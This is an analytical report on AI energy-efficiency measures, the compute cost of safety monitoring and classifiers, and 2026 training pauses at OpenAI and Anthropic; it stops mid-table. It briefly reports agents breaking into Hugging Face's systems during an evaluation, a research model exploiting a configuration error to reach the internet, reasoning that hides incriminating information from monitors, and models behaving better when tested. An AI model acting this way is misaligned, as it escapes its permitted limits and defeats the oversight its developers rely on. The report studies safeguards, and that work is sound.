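The energy a query uses is the power drawn multiplied by the time the answer takes. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) had already proposed the inverse of capability per watt, power per unit of intelligence, but as a theoretical measure derived from the thermodynamics of computing.

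Intelligence per joule is the counterpart of the Green500's measure, operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule. It gives the number of correct answers a system produces per joule, which is η × u ÷ c in the identity at the start of this report, leaving out the energy used by safeguards. Intelligence per watt is not the counterpart, despite its name, because accuracy has no "per second" in it, so dividing it by watts ignores how long the answer takes.

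The two ratios can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The first two rows below are invented. The others come from a test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues in which the same model, MiniMax-M2.5, carried out command-line tasks on an Apple desktop and on a server with eight H100s.

| System | Accuracy | Power | Time | Energy | Points per watt | Points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
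| Slow system | 80% | 100 W | 10 s | 1,000 J | 0.8 | 80 |
| Fast system | 80% | 400 W | 2 s | 800 J | 0.2 | 100 |
| Apple M4 Max | 37.5% | 295 W | 22.3 s | 6,580 J | 0.127 | 5.7 |
| Eight H100s | 39.7% | 1,151 W | 2.0 s | 2,300 J | 0.034 | 17.3 |

The slow system scores four times as high per watt, but the fast one uses less energy for each answer. The fast system also does better under a fixed power limit. With 400 watts, an owner could run four slow systems and get 0.32 correct answers a second, or one fast system and get 0.4. A phone overheats if it draws too much power, but that is a reason to check whether a system stays under the phone's limit, not to compare systems by score per watt.

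Processing queries in batches, as data centres normally do, can lower a system's intelligence per watt even though it uses less energy per query. When the researchers raised the batch size on an Nvidia B200 from one query to 64, its power rose from 255 to 883 watts, while the energy per query for the model Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Intelligence per joule rose twelvefold, but intelligence per watt would have fallen by a factor of about 3.5 unless the power was divided among the 64 queries. Intelligence per joule is therefore the better measure for comparing how much work owners get from their electricity.

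### A million queries on small models

The study mainly aimed to find out how much work could move from data centres to people's own machines. It tested more than 20 "local" models, which use at most 20 billion parameters for each token, on eight kinds of AI chip. Half of the million queries came from real ChatGPT conversations, nearly all the rest came from a collection of reasoning questions, and 38,500 came from two benchmarks. Chat has no answer key, so the researchers counted a chat answer as correct if a language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. They read power from the chips' own software every 50 milliseconds. Such readings can be wrong by 10 to 15 per cent, a larger error than the Green500 allows for even its least accurate meters.

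In the best-known result, local models answered 88.7 per cent of the queries correctly, counting a query as correct if any of the models got it right. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, managed about 71 per cent. Some of the difference arises because models have different strengths, and some of it is luck. One of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, offers ten choices per question, so twenty models guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer 88 per cent of the time. The models were not guessing at random, but a user would still need to know beforehand which model to use for each query to reach 88.7 per cent.

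Intelligence per watt, which is accuracy divided by power, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for the best local model and chip of each year. Accuracy rose from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent, a factor of 3.1. Power, calculated from the accuracies and the published ratios, fell from about 293 to 171 watts, a factor of 1.7. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so on these queries it can contribute at most another 1.4-fold gain, and any further gain has to come from lower power. Intelligence per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months, and faster chips contributed more to this than better models.

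When running the same model, the B200 scored 1.4 times as high per watt as the Apple M4 Max, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as high per joule. Accuracy was the same on both chips, so the gap per watt comes entirely from a difference in power. For Qwen3-8B, the figures imply that the Apple chip drew about 350 watts and the B200 about 250. A draw of 350 watts is surprisingly high for a chip in a desktop computer with a 480-watt power supply, and the same chip drew 240 watts in another of the study's tests. The 1.4 figure is therefore less certain than the gap per joule.

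The comparison also favours the desktop because the B200 handles only one query at a time. An answer from Qwen3-8B took about 15,000 joules on the M4 Max, 28 times as much as on a B200 with a full batch of 64 queries. A home user rarely has enough queries to fill such a batch. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, likewise concludes that a model usually needs more energy per token on a desk than in a data centre.

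### Savings from sending easy queries elsewhere

An inefficient chip can still save energy if it runs a much smaller model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. A "router" program sent each query either to one of four small models on Apple machines or to a 235-billion-parameter model in a data centre. The savings below are relative to sending every query to the large model.

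| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

The researchers regard 80 per cent router accuracy as a realistic target, since earlier work reported 70 to 85 per cent. But the lower rows are just the top row multiplied by the router's accuracy (0.8 × 80.4 = 64.3), because the simulation assumes that every misrouted query goes to the large model. A real router would also send some hard queries to a small model, and its operator would then have to accept a wrong answer or use energy to detect the mistake and run the query again. Realistic savings are therefore probably somewhat below 64 per cent.

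The researchers say that most of the savings come from using smaller models, so the savings don't depend on running them on people's own machines. A data centre could run the same small models in large batches, and the B200 figures suggest that this would save even more.

### Later measurements

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the million-query study, though several groups adopted similar measures in 2026. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) extends such measurements across benchmarks, hardware types and reasoning modes.

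*Token Arena* (2026) compares commercial services by joules per correct answer, the inverse of intelligence per joule. It found a 6.2-fold difference between the best and worst providers of the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The range is plausible given how much batching matters, but the energy figures are estimated from a model of the hardware rather than metered. They are also inconsistent. For one provider, a worked example gives 670 joules per correct answer, while the results table lists 6.2. The paper attributes the gap to requests sharing the chip, but the calculation that produced 670 had already allowed for sharing, so the paper's absolute numbers are not safe to use.

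*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) shows a problem with the ratio itself. It estimates the energy a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, needs for competition mathematics when allowed to reason for different lengths of time.

| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Energy per problem | Points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 46.8 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33.1 |
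| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 25.8 |

Intelligence per joule is highest at a setting where the model solves only about 14 per cent of problems. An owner cannot count on retrying until the answer is correct, because attempts at the same problem are not independent. The problems solved are presumably the easier ones, and a model that cannot solve a hard problem with 4,000 tokens may fail at it every time. This setting would be the right one if attempts were independent and checking answers took no resources, but anyone who wants the hard problems solved has to accept lower intelligence per joule.

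### Watt's Law

In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* (2026), Maryam Khan Cope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies efficiency to national strategy. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so chips became faster without needing much more power. That trend has ended, and Cope argues that electricity now limits AI more than chips do. Her "law", which she calls a rule of thumb, is that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which she measures in tokens per joule.

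Multiplying a data centre's power in joules per second by its efficiency in tokens per joule gives its output in tokens per second. A data centre that draws 100 MW and produces 2 tokens per joule therefore produces 200 million tokens a second, and doubling both its power and its efficiency would quadruple that output. This measure is better than counting chips or megawatts because it includes the effects of memory, networks, software and operations on efficiency. It also fits Jensen Huang's argument that cheap electricity can make up for weak chips, since a country that gets half as many tokens per joule needs twice the power to match another's output.

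Tokens per joule does not measure useful work, because models differ in how many tokens they need to complete a task. Suppose one model produces 10 tokens per joule and needs 2,000 tokens for each task it completes, while another produces 5 per joule and needs 500. On one megawatt, the first produces twice as many tokens but completes 5,000 tasks a second, while the second completes 10,000. Turning Watt's Law into a measure of useful work requires dividing by the tokens per completed task, which the paper does not do.

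The difference is large in practice. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) ran small models on mathematics questions and found that Alibaba's Qwen3 4B typically used around half a watt-hour per question, about three times as much as Google's Gemma3 4B, which used less than a fifth of a watt-hour. Qwen3 4B also wrote about three times as many tokens, so the two models are about equal in tokens per joule, and Watt's Law cannot distinguish them. Longer reasoning can even reduce tokens per joule while improving accuracy. In the estimates for Qwen3-1.7B above, accuracy rises from 3 to 38 per cent as the reasoning gets longer, but the energy per token also rises from 44 to 155 millijoules, so tokens per joule fall by more than two thirds.

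Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of models that outsiders cannot measure, has the same limitation. It gives every model the same number of tokens to process, and warns that actual energy use also depends on how many tokens each model writes.

CSIS also suggests that well-run systems could improve faster than Moore's Law, the old rule that chips double in performance about every two years. The paper's evidence for this is thin. It gives no measurements of tokens per joule over time, and the one trend it cites, operations per second per dollar, doubles more slowly, about every two and a half years. Its practical advice is sounder. Cope recommends yearly reports on the supply of energy to AI and national test sites where companies can learn to raise utilisation, both of which would produce data that nobody now has.

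### Energy per prompt

Developers have published a few figures. In August 2025, Google Cloud estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton values the figure because Google metered the energy in its working systems, whereas most earlier estimates were theoretical or came from small tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query. Magyar Nemzet's *Mennyi vizet iszik a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) cautions that this is a company estimate and not a measurement that holds for every query. Epoch AI's independent estimate for a typical GPT-4o query is close to both, at 0.3 watt-hours.

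The median energy per prompt can be far below the mean when a few prompts use most of the energy. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long reasoning task uses 10, the median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 1.2. Magyar Nemzet reports estimates of tens of watt-hours for long answers from reasoning models. The Decoder made a related criticism of Google, arguing that a figure for one light query draws attention away from the billions of prompts people send.

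Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* also reports that the energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months while the answers got better. This is far faster than the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms alone, but it can include better chips, fuller batches and a switch to smaller models for easy prompts. Without an accuracy score for the same prompts in both years, the figure does not measure capability per joule.

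ETN's *Paljonko ChatGPT-kysely kuluttaa?*, from July 2026, criticizes companies for still not publishing energy use by model and type of query, and says public estimates for one ChatGPT query range from 0.3 to 3 watt-hours. At the 2.5 billion queries a day that the article cites, the service would draw an average of 31 to 313 MW, or between a fortieth and a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2. That range is too wide to show how many tasks a cluster of known size could complete.

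### Small machines and hard tasks

A ratio leaves out quantity, so a phone can outrank a data-centre chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested an iPhone 16 Pro, which produced 1.09 correct answers per kilojoule running a compressed model with 4 billion parameters. A B200 running Qwen3-8B in batches of 64 produced 1.05. Working all day, the phone would give about 900 correct answers and the B200 about 80,000, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of such chips. The phone's lead is much larger per watt. The study reports that it scores about seven times as high as a desktop machine, although dividing the study's accuracy figures by its power figures gives 22 times for the M4 Max. The Green500 avoids the worst of this problem because only the 500 fastest supercomputers can enter. A national ranking by intelligence per joule would need to set a similar minimum size or list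 total power next to the ratio.

The ratios also depend on which tasks go into the average. The million queries are single questions with single answers, and nearly half of the chat queries concern the arts, entertainment, sport and media. At least one small model could handle 99 per cent of the chat queries about architecture and engineering, but only 41 per cent of the reasoning questions in that field. In an earlier account of the study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledged that small models trail the best ones by up to 45 percentage points on work such as using tools, planning over many steps and reading long documents. They later added 245 multi-step tasks, and the software they released, Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt*, now supports several such benchmarks. But they used the 245 tasks to compare downloadable models on different hardware, so the results do not show how far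 those models trail the best commercial ones.

Suppose 95 of every 100 tasks are easy and five are hard. A small model uses 500 joules per attempt and completes all the easy tasks but none of the hard ones, while a frontier model uses 5,000 joules per attempt and completes everything. The small model's intelligence per joule is 9.5 times as high, but it can't complete the hard tasks however much electricity it uses. If the hard tasks are finding a flaw in a bank's software or designing a drug, they may be worth more than the other 95 together. Reporting joules per completed task separately for each level of difficulty would show that the small model completes none of the hard ones.

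## The compute needed to run AI systems safely

Energy per completed task also leaves out the compute an operator uses to keep those tasks safe. No developer appears to publish its total safety overhead (s in the identity for safe tasks per second), but Anthropic and OpenAI have given figures for particular safeguards. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026 because it judged its safeguards inadequate, so for a time it was willing to run less than its hardware could handle.

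### What safeguards use compute for

Most safeguards in daily use are classifiers, models that sort text into allowed and not allowed. One may read each request before the main model answers, and another may read the answer before the user sees it. Agents, which carry out long tasks by running code or using websites, also need checks on their actions, and often on the reasoning they write before acting. All these checks use compute on every task, so that compute is included in s.

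Operators can also repeat a check. Suppose one check uses 5 per cent as much compute as the task and misses one bad answer in ten. Three checks use 15 per cent and, if their mistakes are independent, together miss one bad answer in a thousand. But checkers that are copies of one model could easily all make the same mistakes, in which case three checks would still miss one in ten.

The compute needed for testing before release doesn't depend on how many people use a model, because the developer does this testing once per model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Developers also use compute for red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes "high-compute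 red-teaming" in which the company's strongest models searched for ways out of its closed research environments.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, also takes a fixed amount of work, since one proof covers every run of the program. It is practical for small, critical pieces of software, such as a component that isolates an agent from the internet. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave safely on every request, partly because nobody can define "safely" precisely enough for a proof.

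Some fixed overheads require very little computation but can still stop a cluster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Before a model produces an answer in a research job, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. Any job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, an argument that the job is safe to run. Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until engineers restore it, so a fault in this one safeguard would leave a great many chips idle.

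The two kinds of cost combine as follows:

compute per safe task = c × (1 + s) + F ÷ n

F is the compute used once for each model, mainly for testing, and n is the number of tasks the model completes before its developer replaces it. If testing takes 10²³ FLOP and each task takes 10¹⁷, testing doubles the compute per task for a model that completes a million tasks, but adds 0.1 per cent for one that completes a billion. This fixed compute therefore adds the most per task for small developers and for specialised models with few users.

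### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is a broader idea, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as what is given up to build an aligned AI system, one that does what its developers intend, instead of an unaligned one. This may be developers' time, compute or performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, but if aligning a system removed all its performance, people would have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

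Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) proposed a way to express lost performance as compute. If a safer model needs T per cent more inference compute to match a less safe model's performance on a task, its performance tax is T per cent. A model that always has to make two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike's other example is a model that has to make four attempts at 10 per cent of tasks. He put its tax at 40 per cent, but the first attempt would have been necessary anyway, so the extra compute is 3 × 10, or 30 per cent. These figures exclude the compute for choosing the best attempt.

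A performance tax raises c, the compute per completed task, and the overhead of safeguards multiplies this further. A model with a performance tax of 30 per cent and a safety overhead of 20 per cent uses 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times as much compute per task as a rival model with neither.

OpenAI has used the term "monitorability tax" for the extra compute needed to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one, and its longer written reasoning is easier for a monitor to check. In a hypothetical example, a model a quarter of the size that writes six times as many tokens uses about 1.5 times the compute.

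Leike distinguished the performance tax from the cost of developing an aligned model and from the delay before release. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. The delay had fallen from about nine months to three as OpenAI reused its data and code, but he warned that more capable models would eventually need new methods, so the delay might not keep falling.

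The tax can also be negative. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An operator could therefore give users answers they prefer with less than a hundredth of the compute per token. But this result comes from training a model to be helpful, and as Leike noted, it doesn't include the effect of content restrictions, which can make a model less useful.

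Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, argued that the term had never had a mathematical definition and offered one. Young's theory treats a model's internal state as a point in a space with d dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in it. The tax rate τ (tau) measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the capability directions span. For one capability, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. If they are at right angles, τ is 0 and a developer can improve safety without touching the capability. At 60 degrees τ is 0.25, and if the two directions coincide it is 1. With many capabilities, the theory gives approximately

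τ = τ₀ + m ÷ d

where m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has to fit so much into a limited space. With 100 such capabilities and 10,000 dimensions, m ÷ d is 1 per cent, and doubling the number of dimensions halves it. The remainder, τ₀, comes from capabilities that really do conflict with safety, and it stays the same however large the model becomes. Young presents this as a prediction that developers could test by plotting the tax on each task against model size. It is a useful idea, but nobody can yet convert τ into FLOP, and the result depends on the assumption about directions.

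### Overheads that developers have measured

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the compute needed to run them by counting tokens. The researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges at random from Claude.ai traffic and calculated the average number of tokens in a request, N, and in an answer, M. The input classifier reads N tokens and writes one, and the output classifier reads M and writes none. Some of the other classifiers they compared write out their reasoning before deciding, so the researchers had to run those on the same exchanges to count the tokens they wrote.

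Together, the two classifiers read each token of the exchange about once. The main model also processes each token once, so the overhead in FLOP is roughly the classifiers' size divided by the main model's. Classifiers a quarter as large as the main model would add about 25 per cent. If the main model were four times larger, the same classifiers would add only about 6 per cent. The percentage overhead can therefore fall because the main model has grown, without any change to the safeguard.

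*Exstill* (2026), a review of how leading developers screen their traffic, reports that Anthropic's first screening system had a compute overhead of 23.7 per cent. Refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic also rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic estimated, using traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, that the system's 2026 successor has an overhead of about 1 per cent. The newer system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cutting the overhead from 23.7 to 1 per cent lets the same cluster complete about 22 per cent more tasks (1.237 ÷ 1.01).

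Developers achieve savings of this kind mainly with cascades, in which a first classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a stronger one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in pictures, whose first layer quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples. In language models, the first classifier can be an activation probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while answering. It needs very little compute because no second model has to read the text. The drawback, as *Exstill* points out, is that the stronger classifier receives only what the first one flags. OpenAI also runs some checks alongside or after the answer, which shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the compute needed. A check that finishes late cannot block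 the answer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring agents in the company's own research uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the proportion varies substantially between workloads. Activation classifiers run at every token the model writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute to examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so much of the training compute is inference that a monitor can check.

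| Safeguard | Overhead | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | inference, estimated from Claude.ai traffic |
| Their 2026 successor | about 1% | compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own research | roughly 20% | the inference being monitored |
| OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools | "significant", no figure given | not stated |

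These percentages cannot be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for forbidden content, while OpenAI's monitors look for agents that exceed their authority, which requires following long sequences of actions. The percentages also have different denominators. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference at an overhead of 20 per cent, monitoring would use compute equal to 10 per cent of its total inference. Adding the figures together would be wrong, as would treating any one of them as a developer's total safety overhead.

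### Spending more on fewer actions

Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can switch easily from one model to another. One answer is that a developer need not pay the same tax on every action. Suppose that one action in 1,000 could do serious harm, and that the developer uses 100 times the normal compute on those actions alone, for example on many repeated checks or on a slower model that it has tested far more thoroughly. The average compute per action is then

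0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

or about 10 per cent more than with no safeguards at all.

The calculation assumes that the developer can identify the risky actions perfectly and without using any compute. In practice, the developer needs a screen to flag them, and it will flag some harmless actions too. The table leaves out the compute needed to run the screen and assumes that the screen catches every risky action.

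| Harmless actions flagged by mistake | Actions given 100 times the compute | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 109% |
| 1 in 20 | 5.1% | 504% |

Harmless actions outnumber risky ones by 999 to 1, so a screen that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions flags about ten of them for every risky one. If a screen flagged harmless actions as rarely as Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse harmless queries, 0.05 per cent of the time, the overhead would be about 15 per cent. But refusals come at the end of the process, and a first screen has to flag more than the system finally refuses because later checks clear some of what it flags.

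Missed risks, by contrast, lower the overhead figure. A screen that missed half the risky actions would cut the overhead from 10 to 5 per cent, and the developer would look more efficient because it left those actions unaddressed. Many risks also arise from a series of steps that are each harmless alone. A coding agent may routinely copy files, open connections and send data, but together these steps can be risky. This is presumably why OpenAI's investigators look at the full sequence.

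Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning. It did not monitor every run that used tools. In July, agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation seems to fit neither category, although OpenAI does not state whether it monitored that run. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation for models at Sol's level and above. The incident is good evidence against sorting whole workloads into risky and safe ones in advance, but not against concentration in general, since the new system still saves its most compute-intensive investigations for activity flagged by a classifier that uses little compute.

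The argument is stronger if a developer arranges its systems so that dangerous actions have to pass through a few places. If only a few employees can make payments, a company does not have to guess which of its whole staff might empty the bank account. Similarly, an agent in an offline environment can reach the outside world only through channels that engineers have opened or failed to close. The developer can then run compute-intensive checks on those channels, without needing a classifier to judge every action. This arrangement works better for research than for commercial assistants, whose customers often want them to use the internet.

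Developers may also be able to accept a high tax on work that customers never compare with a rival's. Leike gives the example of using AI systems for alignment research. If the compute for that research would normally be 1 per cent of the cost of developing a new model, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises it to only 11 per cent.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The most direct evidence that safeguards can limit how a cluster is used comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 7 August it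 concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models for that reason before.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August but gave no starting date. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

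The second pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September.

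In both cases, installed compute overstated what OpenAI could run under its own rules. The size of the gap is harder to establish because OpenAI didn't state how many chips stood idle in either its August post or its 1 September post. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August restrictions, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Idle chips lower utilisation. Chips moved to safety testing stay busy but add to fixed overhead, and chips moved to serving customers may produce more finished work than before while delaying the successor model.

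OpenAI was short of compute for customers during at least part of this period. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its compute. The large training run had resumed two weeks earlier.

A rough calculation suggests that the pauses reduced total output less than the monitoring that followed them. If the suspended work normally used 30 per cent of OpenAI's hardware, and nothing replaced it during the roughly 25 days of pauses, the loss would be 0.3 × 25 ÷ 365, or about 2 per cent of a year's output. A permanent 20 per cent monitoring overhead on the same share of hardware would reduce yearly output by 5 per cent, because each unit of work would take 1.2 times as much compute. The 30 per cent is invented,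 but the overhead reduces output more than the pauses whatever the share. The pauses may still have done more commercial harm, since they delayed the most advanced models. OpenAI also dropped the planned release of Astra's successor after it did worse in safety tests, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September. The compute used to train that model had therefore yet to produce any work for customers.

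OpenAI has continued training since October under tighter restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

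On 30 November, without any incident to prompt it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the pre-training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It also trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Isolation may also lower utilisation, since other jobs cannot easily use an isolated cluster's spare chips.

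According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This rule restricts how Anthropic may use a finished model but need not leave any chips idle, so it would not show up in a count of the company's hardware, or even of the hardware in use.

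### Whether the measure rewards weak safeguards

A ranking by compute per "safe" task favours less careful developers unless every developer has to meet the same safety standard. Comparisons of one developer over time have the same problem. Suppose OpenAI had monitored half of its tool-using inference before August and all of it afterwards, and that monitoring added 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covered. Its overall overhead would have risen from 10 to 20 per cent, and its measured output from the same amount of compute would have fallen by about 8 per cent, even though it had become more careful.

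There is no common standard, and the leading companies disagreed publicly about what one would require. In August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right, since their models and problems differed, but each applied its own standard. Companies can also change their standards. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

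OpenAI has since asked for shared rules, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose ground to faster competitors. Its *Pacing our model development* calls for California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI has an interest in this, because it already pays for such monitoring and its rivals would have to pay too. The proposal is still reasonable, but it would make overheads comparable only if the law also specified how good the monitoring had to be. Otherwise, one company could comply with a single classifier that uses little compute, and another with a system that uses a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors.

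Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in November and proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for this prediction error, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI measured these on a sample of its internal code, so they can't be compared with figures measured on another company's data. The measure also doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training, so Pachocki recommends combining several measures. Even a perfect ceiling would only determine when a safety standard applies, and developers would still have to agree on what the standard requires.

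Some failures would remain however much compute a developer used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described kinds of failure in a long-running model that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. Running the same tests ten times as often would probably not have helped, because the company first had to see the failures in use and then design new tests for them. The September incident began with a configuration error. According to The Insider, a monitor detected it, so the compute used for monitoring was useful, but engineers still had to correct the error. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and a second monitor reading the same text cannot find information that the model did not write down.

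Defenders of the measure can reply that accuracy scores had the same problem. Researchers can't measure intelligence per joule until they choose a set of questions, and a company could look efficient by choosing easy ones. The field dealt with this by agreeing on benchmarks. Researchers could likewise agree on a safety test and a pass mark, then compare how much compute each developer needs to pass.

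This works fairly well for known kinds of misuse. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares combinations of safeguards in one controlled evaluation, measuring their effect on successful attacks, the system's usefulness, memory and delay. Among the combinations that screen requests, the smallest to cut successful attacks by at least 85 per cent has about 7 billion parameters. The smallest to reach 90 per cent has 14 billion, and the smallest to reach 94 per cent has 27 billion. The required memory roughly doubles at each step, while all three reduce usefulness by between 10 and 12 per cent. A buyer or regulator can use these results to see how much memory and loss of usefulness a chosen level of safety involves, which an overhead figure alone would not show.

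The reply is much weaker for rare and serious failures. A few thousand questions are enough to distinguish a model with 70 per cent accuracy from one with 80 per cent. But if a system completes n independent test tasks without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Completing 54,000 tasks without a failure, the number in OpenAI's Astra simulation, would put the rate below one in 18,000. A cluster completing 1,200 tasks a second could still fail every 15 seconds. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 10¹⁷ per task, about a tenth of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V3.

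Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers change their methods once a test is public, whereas the answer to a mathematics question stays the same. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, and OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its results for Astra. More test tasks of the same kind would reduce the statistical margin of error but would not show whether the tests resemble real use.

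## How governments and analysts rank countries by compute

The usual rankings compare countries by installed compute, without allowing for safeguards or for how busy the hardware is. The most frequently quoted figures come from Epoch AI, which found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. These shares are based on where the machines are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the study behind them, warns that location does not necessarily determine who uses a machine, because cloud companies rent out many of them to customers elsewhere. People who quote the figures often leave out this warning. For example, *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites Epoch AI for the statement that the United States "controls" about 75 per cent of frontier AI compute.

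### Location, ownership and use

Newer estimates use customs records to track where chips go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying the same data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

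Counting by owner lowers China's share further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

| Measure | United States | China | Period |
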